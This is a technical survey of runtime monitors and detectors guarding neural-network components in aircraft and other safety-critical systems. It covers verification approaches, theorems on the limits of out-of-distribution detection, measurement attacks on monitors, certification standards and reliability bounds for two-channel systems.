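| Safety net on a grid | At every grid point, the advice is the table's | The table gives safe advice, the nearest grid point is near enough, and the sensor values are right |
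| Verifying ahead | The barrier conditions hold long enough for the fallback to act | The model of motion and the observed state are right, every computation finishes on time, and the fallback works |
| Monitoring outputs | The modelled aircraft stays on the taxiway at an acceptable angle | The model of motion and the starting position are right, and stopping is safe |

All four also assume that the checking code does what its designers intended. Most entries in the last column are claims about a particular table, model or program, which engineers can examine without anticipating every strange input.

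The specification is the least secure of these. A safety net reproduces its table faithfully, including any bad advice in it. Researchers compared an operational ACAS X table with mathematically proved safe regions and found that parts of the table are provably safe, but they also found counterexamples. Damour and colleagues treat the table as the requirement because aviation authorities have recognised it as a standard. They still ran simulations to compare their system's behaviour with the table's, because they considered a network too opaque for agreement with the table to be enough on its own.

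A proof may not hold for the code that runs on the aircraft, because the proof may treat numbers as exact while a processor rounds them. Near the boundary between two advisories, a rounding error can change the answer. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, 2025) treats such errors as disturbances chosen by an opponent. If the controller is provably safe against every disturbance up to some size, a tool can generate lower-precision code whose errors stay below that size. Testing every grid point, as in HCAS and VCAS, runs the actual network and so includes its rounding, provided the aircraft's processor rounds the same way as the workstation used for the tests. The rest of the check is ordinary software, for which aviation has an established standard, DO-178C.

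### When the check's own inputs are wrong

None of these proofs covers the sensors. If an intruder is 1,500 feet away but a faulty sensor reports 4,900, the check correctly finds that 4,900 lies in the verified region, and the network gives advice that is right for an intruder 4,900 feet away. The detector has missed no departure from the region and is still complete. The aircraft may collide anyway, because the certificate and the check both apply to the reported distance, not the actual one.

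The numbers a check uses may come from someone else. Christensen and colleagues assume that every aircraft carries ADS-B, equipment that broadcasts the aircraft's own position, so the check would depend partly on what the intruder transmits.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) works out what happens when an attacker controls some of the measurements in a mobile phone network where a learned controller balances the load between cells. A monitor hands control to a verified fallback when the load approaches an unsafe level, but much of its data comes from handsets, which an attacker can buy.

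The main theorem concerns a monitor that steps in only when the true state has come too close to the limit. If the attacker can corrupt any q measurement channels, and there is no noise, such a monitor can guarantee safety exactly when the remaining channels still determine the safety-relevant part of the state after the removal of any 2q of them. (The attacker must also be able to steer the system into the states that the monitor cannot distinguish.)

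Distance sensors illustrate the factor of two. Suppose the verified region ends at 5,000 feet, and one sensor reports 4,900 while another reports 5,100. If either could be corrupt, no amount of computing power can determine which is right, because both explanations fit the readings equally well. A third sensor resolves this, because at least two of the three are uncorrupted and will agree. Protecting against one corrupted sensor therefore requires enough sensors that the distance can still be determined after removing any two.

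Al-Eryani simulated an attack on a ring of six cells with eight channels. The configuration tolerates one corrupted channel, but the attacker had corrupted two. A monitor that accepted the attacker's preferred explanation of the readings never intervened. Its estimate of the load deviation shrank towards zero while the true deviation passed the safe limit at step 16 and reached 53 times that limit.

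A more cautious monitor considers every state that fits the readings and switches to the fallback if any such state is too close to the limit. It kept the system safe, and the deviation peaked at 58% of the limit. However, an attacker who can push the system part of the way towards the limit can trigger the fallback at will. The monitor prevents a loss of safety but allows a loss of availability, which is an improvement only if the fallback is safe to use for long periods.

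Trusted measurements can remove the difficulty. Base stations keep some counters that handsets cannot forge. With two of these in the simulated network, the design still tolerated only one corrupted channel. With three, the trusted counters determined the state by themselves, so all six handset channels could be corrupt. This moves the assumption to the integrity of the base station, which the analysis takes as given. The results are for a linear model. With measurement noise, even the cautious monitor is safe only if the noise stays within an assumed bound.

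### Few inputs or a trusted state

Safety nets quickly become impractical as the number of inputs grows. With all five inputs of ACAS Xu free to vary, Damour and colleagues counted about 36.8 billion boxes, 121,000 times as many as they verified. Their faster network took two days to verify, so at that rate the same equipment would need more than 600 years. Grid testing takes less computation per point, but Christensen and colleagues estimate about 1.2 billion points for each part of a full-range ACAS Xu. If a network still failed on 0.35% of them, each part would need about four million stored points.

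Proving the check complete is infeasible when the input is an image. Splitting the range of each of the runway detector's 196,608 inputs in half would produce 2 to the power of 196,608 boxes, a number with more than 59,000 digits.

Verifying ahead and monitoring outputs avoid that count because they work with a few physical quantities. They need a trusted source for those quantities, or a model good enough to stand in for one. A landing aircraft that gets its position from satellite navigation as well as from its camera might meet this condition. If the camera is the only source, the quantities come from the network whose reliability is in question, and a check on the images will usually have to be a learned detector.

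## Why can a learned detector not be proved complete in general?

To build a learned detector for a camera system, engineers typically collect images that the network should handle and fit a rule that accepts images like them. They have few or no examples of images the detector must reject, because these include conditions nobody has encountered yet. To prove the detector complete, they would have to show that a rule fitted to acceptable inputs rejects every unacceptable one.

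A detector that rejects every input is complete, so the difficulty is to be complete while still accepting most of the inputs that the network should handle. Learning theorists have studied this problem as OOD detection. Their theorems are about distributions of inputs, not verified regions, but they apply to R whenever designers know R only through a sample of inputs. Designers with an explicit description of R can often use an exact check instead.

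### Learning without examples of departures

The framework comes from Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. In service, a share α of the inputs comes from an out-distribution and the rest from an in-distribution. All the training examples come from the in-distribution. Leaving aside how the network labels what it accepts, the risk of a detector h is

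risk_α(h) = (1 − α)·F(h) + α·M(h)

where F(h) is the share of in-distribution inputs that it rejects and M(h) is the share of out-distribution inputs that it accepts.

A situation consists of an in-distribution, an out-distribution and a value of α. OOD detection is learnable for a family of situations if some learning method satisfies

E[risk_α(hₙ) − inf risk_α] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0 as n grows,

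in every situation in the family. Here hₙ is the detector that the method produces from n examples, and inf risk_α is the lowest risk that the available detectors can approach. This is a weaker demand than completeness, because it tolerates some missed departures at every n.

Fang and colleagues prove that learning is possible only if, for every α from 0 up to 1,

inf risk_α = (1 − α)·inf F + α·inf M.

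In words, a single detector must be able to come close to the best possible result on both false alarms and missed departures. The training examples contain no information about α, so a method produces the same detector whether departures are rare or common, and that detector has to be nearly the best in both cases.

Suppose that hazy images make up 20% of acceptable inputs and half of all departures, and that everything else is easy to tell apart. If α is the share of inputs that are departures, accepting haze gives an error rate of 0.5α and rejecting it gives 0.2(1 − α). Accepting is better when α is below about 29%, and rejecting is better above that. Collecting more acceptable images won't show which side of that threshold α is on. The condition also fails formally. Its right-hand side is zero, because a detector that accepts everything has no false alarms and one that rejects everything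 misses no departures, but no single detector achieves both.

The same thing happens whenever the two distributions overlap and the available detectors can avoid each kind of error separately. The family of all possible situations includes overlapping ones, so OOD detection isn't learnable for that family unless the available detectors all divide the inputs in the same way. Fang and colleagues prove similar results for AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks acceptable inputs above unacceptable ones across all thresholds, so moving the threshold doesn't help either.

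Many learned detectors reduce an image to a single score, or to a few values from inside the network, and an input in R can produce the same score or values as one outside it. Overlap can therefore matter for R even though every input is either in R or outside it.

### When the distributions don't overlap

Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection is still not learnable for the family of all non-overlapping situations if three things hold: for every input, some available detector rejects it; there is no limit on how many inputs a detector can accept; and the available detectors have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of inputs that the class can sort into "accept" and "reject" in every possible way. For straight lines dividing a plane, it is three. In ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that enough examples will lead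 to a good rule, but that guarantee fails here because the examples are all of one kind.

For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, learning is possible in the non-overlapping case exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the guarantee may require a larger sample than anyone could collect.

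Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, asked whether the definition was too strict. It requires uniform learning, in which one number of examples is enough for every situation in the family. In non-uniform learning, the method may keep drawing examples until it is ready to stop, and some situations may need far more than others. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that non-uniform learning is also impossible if designers assume only that the distributions don't overlap, even when the method can choose any detector.

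Their counterexample uses rules of the form "accept every number from 0 to 1 except one". The examples never include the forbidden number, but any finite sample also misses infinitely many permitted ones, so a detector can't tell from the sample which number to reject. If every departure is the forbidden number, a detector that accepts it misses them all. A detector can be safe only by rejecting whatever it hasn't seen, which may be nearly everything. This class of rules has a VC dimension of one, so the example disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension would suffice if the class contained a perfect detector.

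No learning method guarantees an expected risk below α(1 − α) in every non-overlapping situation, where α is the fraction of inputs that are departures. If one input in ten is a departure, this bound is 9%, only one percentage point below the 10% risk of a detector that accepts every input.

Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Suppose there are arbitrarily large sets of inputs for which every division into acceptable inputs and departures occurs in some situation in the family. If the family also doesn't restrict how often each input occurs, then no fixed number of examples suffices for the whole family, because however many inputs the designers have seen, every verdict on the others remains possible.

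*GradPCA* (2025) proves a simpler version: for any detector and any in-distribution, some out-distribution makes the detector no better than guessing. For example, if the detector accepts 95% of acceptable inputs, the out-distribution can be one from which it also accepts 95%. The detector is then wrong on half of an equal mix of the two. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the out-distribution could be a copy of the in-distribution. It matters more for completeness that if a detector accepts even one input outside R, it will accept everything drawn from an out-distribution concentrated on that input.

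### Assumptions that make learning possible

Stronger assumptions change the result. Garov and Chaudhuri give a detector for each case in which learning succeeds.

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every departure is more than a known distance τ from every acceptable input | Accept anything within τ of an example | Non-uniform learning succeeds; uniform learning needs a known limit on the extent of the acceptable region |
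| One of the two distributions has a density that changes gradually, within known limits | Accept small neighbourhoods of the examples, or regions where examples are dense | As above |
| The acceptable region is convex, and its inputs have a density | Accept everything that lies between examples | Non-uniform learning succeeds; uniform learning can fail with two or more input values |
| The acceptable region is convex | None works in general | Even non-uniform learning can fail with two or more input values |

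A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Convexity alone is not enough, because nearly all the acceptable inputs might lie on the rim of a circle. The smallest convex region containing any finite number of examples is then a polygon, which touches the rim only at its corners.

A short proof shows that the learned detectors that assume a gap of τ or a convex region with a density are complete if their assumption is true, meaning they never accept a departure. But the assumption may be false for a verified region. Suppose the examples are intruder distances from 1,200 to 4,800 feet, and the designers assume that R is convex, so the detector accepts 3,050 feet. If verification failed between 3,000 and 3,100 feet, R has a hole there and the detector misses departures. Such holes are common enough that safety nets exist to store them.

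The gap assumption fails for R itself, because a continuous region has inputs just outside its edge. It could still hold for the inputs that occur in service, but that is a claim about the environment. As with safety nets, the work required also grows steeply with the number of input values. If each value runs from 0 to 1 and τ allows a change of 0.1 in each, covering every combination takes 3,125 well-placed examples for five values and about 95 trillion for 20.

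Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data have helpful properties like these. If so, a designer who relies on such a detector also relies on those properties continuing to hold in service.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Another argument that detection is hard concerns adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a good enough detector for such inputs could be used to build a classifier that handles them correctly without a detector.

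We call a network and its detector robust at distance e around an input x if they accept x, label it correctly, and either reject or correctly label every input within e of x. We can then build a classifier that handles an input z as follows.

1. If the detector accepts z, return the network's label for z.
2. If it rejects z, search all inputs within e/2 of z for one that it accepts, and return the label of that input.

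This classifier is correct for every z within e/2 of x. If the detector accepts z, the label is correct, because z is within e of x. If it rejects z, the search must find something, because x itself is within e/2 of z and the detector accepts x. Whatever input w the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

d(x, w) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, w) ≤ e/2 + e/2 = e,

so w also has the correct label. The same argument explains why a code that can detect a given number of transmission errors can correct half as many. Tramèr proves the converse too: a classifier robust at e/2 yields a detector robust at e.

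Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published defences. For 12 of them, the reported detection results implied a classifier much more robust than any researchers had built. One defence, tested on small photographs in ten classes, reportedly achieved 75% accuracy against changes of size 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes half that size, 1.45, but the best existing classifier achieved only 30%. Another defence reportedly worked on handwritten digits against changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. Most of the developers had tried only fixed attacks, not attacks designed to defeat their detector. Researchers later broke some of the defences.

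Step 2 of the reduction is intractable for a neural network, so a fast robust detector could exist even if no fast robust classifier did. Tramèr replies that robust classification seems to be limited by training data rather than computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. The theorem doesn't rule out robust detection, since human vision suggests that robust classifiers can exist. It applies only to changes of limited size around inputs that the system already handles correctly, so it doesn't cover fog or an unfamiliar airport. It also doesn't cover a sticker over part of the image, because the usual measure of a sticker's size doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

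### Guarantees for a batch of inputs

The impossibility theorems of Fang and colleagues and of Garov and Chaudhuri concern detectors fitted only to acceptable inputs. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, showed that much more is possible with a batch of inputs from service, even without knowing the correct answers for them. Their learning method produces a classifier h and a set of inputs to accept. With high probability,

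Pr(reject a training-type input) + Pr(accept a service input and get it wrong) ≤ ε.

The service inputs can come from any distribution. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works in three steps.

1. Train h on the labelled examples.
2. Search the same class of rules for a rule c that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many accepted inputs in the batch.
3. Reject every input on which h and c disagree, and repeat from step 2 until no such rule remains.

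This works because the correct rule is in the class and agrees with h on the training examples. If h were wrong on many of the accepted inputs, step 2 could pick the correct rule as c, so the algorithm would not have stopped. An adversary who finds a single error can send the same input repeatedly. Each copy looks ordinary by itself, so the algorithm has to examine the whole batch to detect the suspicious cluster.

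The guarantee requires a class of rules with a finite VC dimension that contains the correct rule, which must not change between training and service. It limits rejections only for inputs like the training examples, so the system may reject everything in unfamiliar conditions. It also requires a lot of data. For a VC dimension of 10, with 100,000 training examples and a batch of the same size, the theorem limits errors in service to about 20% and rejections of training-type inputs to about 10%. With ten million of each, the limits are about 2.3% and 1.2%. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some classes, reaching an error rate of ε takes a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension divided by ε². For a VC dimension of 10 and an error rate of one in a million, that is around ten trillion examples, up to a constant factor.

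Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the method reject the whole batch instead. If it accepts, then with high probability its classifier has an error rate of at most ε on the distribution that produced the batch. It must accept if that distribution matches the training distribution. They call this second requirement "completeness", which is different from the completeness of a detector. One of their algorithms averages the input values, their pairwise products, and so on over the batch, and rejects the batch if any of these averages differs too much from that of the training distribution.

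They assume nothing about the inputs encountered in service, but they restrict the class of rules and the training distribution. Their efficient algorithms cover rules such as decision trees and halfspaces, which divide the inputs with a flat boundary, when the training inputs follow a standard distribution such as a Gaussian. For some other natural classes, including convex sets, they prove that the running time must grow exponentially with the number of values in each input.

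Later work has relaxed several of these conditions. Early tests could reject a batch because of a minuscule shift, but the methods in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) must accept any shift below a set size. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends batch testing to neural networks of fixed depth. It requires training inputs to be bounded or rarely extreme, and proves that some limit on extreme correct answers is also necessary once the network is in use.

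*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduced the running time of methods that reject individual inputs, for several classes of rules. Its guarantee weakens quickly when no rule in the class is perfect. If the best rule gets 1% of the training inputs wrong and the designers permit 10% rejections, the limit on accepted errors is at least 20%. Assumptions about the training distribution also seem hard to avoid. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proved that without such assumptions, rejecting whole batches is computationally as hard as rejecting individual inputs. Even for halfspaces, an efficient method that made no such assumptions would solve learning problems that theorists widely believe to be intractable.

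One quantity stays out of reach however large the batch is. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, starts from a standard bound:

error in service ≤ error in training + λ + discrepancy.

Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the discrepancy, which measures how much the classifier's disagreement with the rules in the class differs between the two sets of inputs. The term λ is the lowest combined error, in training and in service, that any single rule in the class achieves. Stavropoulos shows how to remove the training-error term, but λ remains, and in general nobody can estimate it without correct answers for inputs seen in service. For example, if a country changed the meaning of a traffic sign, photographs of the sign would look the same as before, so the batch would pass every test even though the network would now be wrong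 about the sign.

Unlabelled inputs can also fail to distinguish harmless change from contamination. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) considers detectors that adjust their threshold in service. Suppose that the contaminating inputs get the same scores as the most unusual acceptable ones. The detector cannot tell whether the batch contains contamination or whether acceptable inputs have become more unusual. If it must keep false alarms to a rate a in the second case, it catches at most

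a / (p + a(1 − p))

of the contamination in the first, where p is the contaminated share of the batch. With 5% false alarms and 10% contamination, it catches at most about 34%.

All these batch guarantees limit an error rate, so they allow some accepted inputs to get wrong answers. They also apply to later inputs only if those come from the same distribution as the batch. An aircraft that flies into new weather needs a new batch, but it has to act before it has collected one.

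### What a completeness proof has to assume

Garov and Chaudhuri define a procedure that makes the necessary assumption exact. Let 𝒟 be the family of situations that the designers consider possible, and S the sample of acceptable inputs. The procedure accepts the set

B(S) = all inputs x such that x is not a departure in any situation in 𝒟 that is consistent with S.

If the true situation belongs to 𝒟, this detector never accepts a departure.

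A detector that accepts any input outside B(S) cannot be proved complete from S and 𝒟 alone, because some situation in 𝒟 fits all the examples and makes that input a departure. If 𝒟 includes such a situation for every unseen input, B(S) contains only the examples. To prove a useful detector complete, designers therefore have to rule out every situation in which an unseen input they want it to accept would be a departure. More acceptable examples can rule out some of these situations, but only the choice of 𝒟 can connect the examples to unseen inputs.

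For the runway detector, accepting images from a new airport would require a reason why nothing about that airport could put an image outside R. The training images cannot supply the whole reason, though knowledge of optics or the camera might supply part of it.

Designers can sometimes make an assumption about the correct answers instead. Klivans and colleagues (2026) consider a learning method that can obtain the correct answer for any input it selects before the system enters service. If the correct rule is a halfspace, there is an efficient method that needs no batch and, with high probability, is right on every input it accepts.

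Each input x is scaled to length one, and the correct answer is the sign of w·x, where w is an unknown vector of length one. The method uses its questions to find an estimate v within γ/3 of w, where γ is a chosen margin. Then v·x and w·x differ by at most γ/3. If the detector accepts only inputs for which v·x is at least 2γ/3 in absolute value, v·x and w·x have the same sign for every accepted input, regardless of the weather or an adversary's actions.

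This proof about a learned detector leaves no gap for unforeseen inputs. But it requires the correct answers to follow a halfspace exactly, and someone must supply the correct answer for any point the method selects. For a camera, many of those points would be arrays of meaningless pixels. Designers also have no simple class of rules that they know contains the correct rule for finding runways.

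## Is the detector simpler than the component it guards?

People who build runtime checks can admit that nobody has proved a particular detector complete and still reject the regress objection. They argue that the detector is much simpler than the network, so engineers can assure it by ordinary means. On this view, it doesn't matter that the unproved claim has moved to the detector, because engineers know how to examine it.

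The computer scientist Lui Sha put the idea into the title of a 2001 article on the Simplex principle, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with sorting. Engineers who have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one can still use the fast one if they allow it only to rearrange the list, not to add, delete or alter items. A verified check then tests whether the result is in order, in a single pass. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The system therefore always sorts correctly, whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that a person could take the fast program's place.

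It is often impossible to tell whether a controller's command is correct. Sha's Simplex architecture therefore checks only whether the system would still be within its stability margin after carrying out the command. It rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest, even though they may be incorrect. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a simpler secondary one based on the Boeing 747's control laws, with which engineers had more than 25 years' experience. Under the main controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller could keep it stable.

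### Who has to meet the highest standard

Aviation has a standard based on this idea. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) offers runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for functions that have been difficult to certify. It also lets developers upgrade the complex function after certification with less recertification.

Each part's assurance level, from A for the most critical functions to E for the least, determines how rigorous its development must be and how much evidence it needs. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that, under the standard, designers first work out what level the complex function's job requires. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function must then all meet that level, so a network that does a Level A job needs a Level A monitor.

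In return, the network can meet a lower level, typically C. Sha describes a flight control system that already mixes levels, with a Level C guidance system steering a Level A autopilot. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby associate the lower levels with failure rates of roughly one in a million to one in a thousand. The most critical aircraft functions need about one in a billion per hour.

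The standard explicitly moves the burden of proof from the network to the monitor. This helps only if the monitor can be verified. Fenn and colleagues list three conditions that current practice sets for pairing a Level A monitor with a Level C network.

1. The network must itself reach at least Level C, and designers can take credit for a reduction only once. If they have already lowered the requirement because another aircraft system provides protection, they can't lower it again because of the monitor.
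2. The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the network under all operating conditions.
3. No failure of the network may cause the monitor to fail.

Fenn and colleagues think designers could in principle meet the third condition by isolating the two parts from each other. They have doubts about detecting every failure, and they are unsure that a neural network can reach Level C. Detecting every failure is close to the completeness requirement in the regress argument, so certification practice imposes that requirement at the highest level of rigour.

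The third condition also affects what data a detector may use. Many networks need their images rescaled or normalised first. Fenn and colleagues point out that if the monitor uses the same processed images, the processing code needs Level A assurance too. Nagarajan and colleagues similarly explain that the monitor shouldn't directly use data from an unassured source. A learned detector that examines the network's internal values does use such data, because the network itself is unassured.

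Safety nets get no reduction in the requirement, because nothing else checks the network's answer when the store holds no correction. Fenn and colleagues conclude that the network, the table and the check must all meet the full requirement. The same reasoning applies to any design in which a certificate is the only protection for accepted inputs, so the certificate and the tool that produced it must be good enough for Level A.

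Designers also have to establish what Nagarajan and colleagues call coverage. At every operating point of the complex function, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, designers must build it or forbid operation there. With speeds and distances, they can go through the operating points systematically. With a camera, they can list distances and lighting conditions, but each entry stands for an enormous number of possible images.

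### A monitor that may be perfect

If a monitor really is simple, its simplicity makes the reliability of the whole system easier to reason about mathematically. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) develops the mathematics from a problem at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. The plant has two protection systems, and either can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. Its designers had to show only that it would fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

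Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never violate the critical safety properties, however long it operates. Let p_A be the probability that channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that channel B is not perfect. Then

Pr(both fail on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

The proof has three steps.

1. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
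2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B is either perfect or imperfect for all demands at once. If we already know p_A, finding out that B is imperfect tells us nothing more about whether A will fail on this demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

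If both are 1 in 1,000, the system fails on at most one demand in a million. Showing this directly by testing would take a very large number of trials, but an engineer may be able to show each of the two 1 in 1,000 figures.

The third step doesn't work for two channels that each fail occasionally, because demands that are hard for one may also be hard for the other. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues therefore limit the product bound to special cases in which the second channel is simple enough that it might be perfect.

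For a monitor watching a component that runs continuously, Littlewood and Rushby derive a similar bound on the rate of undetected failures:

failure rate ≤ M + F_A × P_B.

F_A is the component's failure rate, P_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures caused by parts the two share, such as sensors. Suppose a network fails once in 1,000 hours, its monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, and shared sensors cause one failure in ten million hours. The bound is then 1.1 failures per million hours.

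These results assume, among other things, that the critical properties are the right ones and that the safe state really is safe. Shutting down a reactor is usually safe, but an aircraft's fallback still has to fly the aircraft. The assessors also don't know p_A and p_B, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. If they see A fail in a test, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood requirements that also apply to B.

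Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability C that some common cause defeats both channels:

Pr(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B.

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a plausible, cautious value for C. With that value and 1 in 1,000 for each channel, the bound rises from 1 in a million to 11 in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the common cause, so improving the monitor further would hardly help.

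They also report a method that needs no assumption about how the beliefs are linked. If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 1,000 and 90% confident that p_B is, the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so the assessor can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 1 in a million.

### Perfect at what?

A probability of perfection is meaningless until someone specifies what the monitor should do. A learned detector has at least three possible specifications.

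The easiest claim to establish is that the detector rejects any input whose score passes the threshold. The claim is about ordinary software, and careful engineers might well give it a 99.9% chance of being true. But it doesn't connect the score to R.

A second specification is completeness, which requires the detector to catch every departure. p_B is then the probability that at least one missed departure exists. For a detector fitted to images, p_B is presumably close to 1. If a test finds a single missed departure, p_B is exactly 1, because one failure destroys a claim of perfection, as Littlewood and Rushby say. The bound is then p_A × 1, the same as for the network with no detector.

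The third is that the detector must reject every input on which the network would do harm. This is easier to satisfy, since missing a departure doesn't matter if the network still handles the input correctly. Published detectors still fail comparable tests, as the three combined monitors in the runway experiment did.

Substituting the detector's miss rate for p_B does not fix the calculation, because p_B is a single probability about the detector as a whole, while the miss rate is a chance per departure. The miss rate can also be much higher for harmful departures, as in the earlier invented example. Any claim about the benefit of an imperfect detector therefore needs evidence about which departures it misses.

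A check that compares five numbers with stored limits is much less likely to contain a fault. Littlewood and Rushby consider imperfection probabilities between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for simple software that engineers have analysed thoroughly, so 1 in 1,000 is reasonable for such a check.

Even a check that works perfectly can monitor the wrong thing. On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled repeatedly. An onboard monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as evidence that a data bus had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered an automatic reset, exactly as its designers had specified, and the pilots' displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

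Littlewood and Rushby conclude that engineers have to measure how well a monitored property matches the event it stands for as a reliability, not as perfection, because the match is better in some situations than in others. This is a serious problem for learned detectors, because even a correctly computed out-of-distribution score is only an indicator of whether an image lies in R.

### A short program for a hard problem

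Part of the disagreement about simplicity arises because "simple" has several meanings. In *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum distinguish the inherent complexity of a problem from the complexity of the program that addresses it, and both from the resources needed to run that program. Checking that a list is in order is simple in all three respects. Deciding whether a photograph shows a fully visible runway in clear daylight is a hard problem, even if the final step is one line of code that compares a score with a threshold. The complexity is usually in the network that produces the score.

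A detector can still have an easier problem than the network, since it doesn't have to locate the runway to within a few pixels. Separate sensors can also make some checks easy. One design that Fenn and colleagues discuss uses its own sensing channel to monitor conditions known to degrade the network. A light meter, which needs no machine learning, could show that it is too dark for a network trained on daylight images. It would not detect a smear on the camera lens, though, and engineers can add sensors only for conditions they already know to be a problem.

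Some designers check the proposed action rather than the image. A self-driving car's network might identify the surrounding objects while conventional code checks that the planned path doesn't hit any of them. Engineers can verify that code, but it relies on the network to locate the objects correctly.

A fatal collision in Arizona on 18 March 2018 shows the limits of this approach. An Uber test car hit a pedestrian who was walking with a bicycle. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and unknown. Because the classification kept changing, the tracking software never established her direction of travel. Even a perfectly verified check on the car's planned path would have had no prediction of her path to compare it with.

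### Guarding the guards

Some useful guards need learned perception, which nobody can strongly assure, so Bloomfield and Rushby propose guarding those guards too. A first guard may use machine learning, with a simpler or different system monitoring it, and the sequence must end in a guard that engineers can build and assure conventionally.

Their model is a nuclear power station with three layers of control. The operational system runs the plant efficiently. A limitation system keeps the plant within safe limits while it runs. If the limitation system fails, a shutdown system stops the reactor. The safety claim depends only on the shutdown system. The limitation system just has to make shutdowns rare, because they are expensive and disruptive.

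A car could work in a similar way. Suppose the main network classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. An emergency system with simple sensors would detect an obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A middle layer, which also uses machine learning but builds a cruder picture of the road, could have changed lanes earlier in case the object was solid.

This arrangement is a counterexample to the premise that every further detector must be complete. The middle layer can be incomplete because it supports only the claim that emergency braking will be tolerably rare, a claim that a learned detector with a measured miss rate can support. The last layer still has to be adequate for every hazard the safety case assigns to it.

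Bloomfield and Rushby compare several arrangements, which differ mainly in where the guard gets its information.

| Arrangement | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| Conventional backup guard that doesn't depend on learned perception | Assurable, but its coverage and its interventions need justification |
| Conventional check on actions, using the main network's picture of the scene | Not assurable |
| The same check, using a picture built by two different perception systems | Weakly assurable |
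| The previous arrangement plus a conventional backup guard | Assured by the backup, which has to act less often |
| Several backup guards, each for particular circumstances, with a selector | Assured if the selector is assured as well |

The last arrangement depends on "micro-ODDs", operating domains narrow enough for one simple guard, such as "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph". In traffic, the guard might combine radar with emergency braking. On a highway, it might use cameras and conventional image processing to cover a longer range, and reduce speed. Each guard then has a smaller perception problem, and it should cause fewer false alarms because it is active only where it works well.

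Another detector has to determine which micro-ODD the car is in. If it mistakes a city street for a highway, it may switch off the guard that the car needs. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby expected this selector to need machine learning, though for a task simple enough that developers might assure it adequately. In their 2025 revision, they also consider it conceivable that a selector could work without machine learning. A map and a satellite position might identify the micro-ODD in most cases, but they wouldn't show that roadworks had sent pedestrians onto the highway. Until someone builds and assures such a selector, narrowing the domains shrinks the unproved claim but doesn't remove it.

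### Where the chain ends

For some aircraft, the chain of guards ends in a simple check. The German Aerospace Center has studied ALAADy, an uncrewed cargo aircraft that flies low over unpopulated areas. Nagarajan and colleagues describe its outermost guard as a geofence, which terminates the flight if the aircraft crosses a set boundary. The geofence compares a position with stored coordinates, so it needs no learned perception and works the same way whatever the flight software does. The safety case still has to show that the navigation system is accurate, that the boundary leaves enough room to end the flight, and that nobody lives inside it, but these are familiar engineering questions, though difficult ones.

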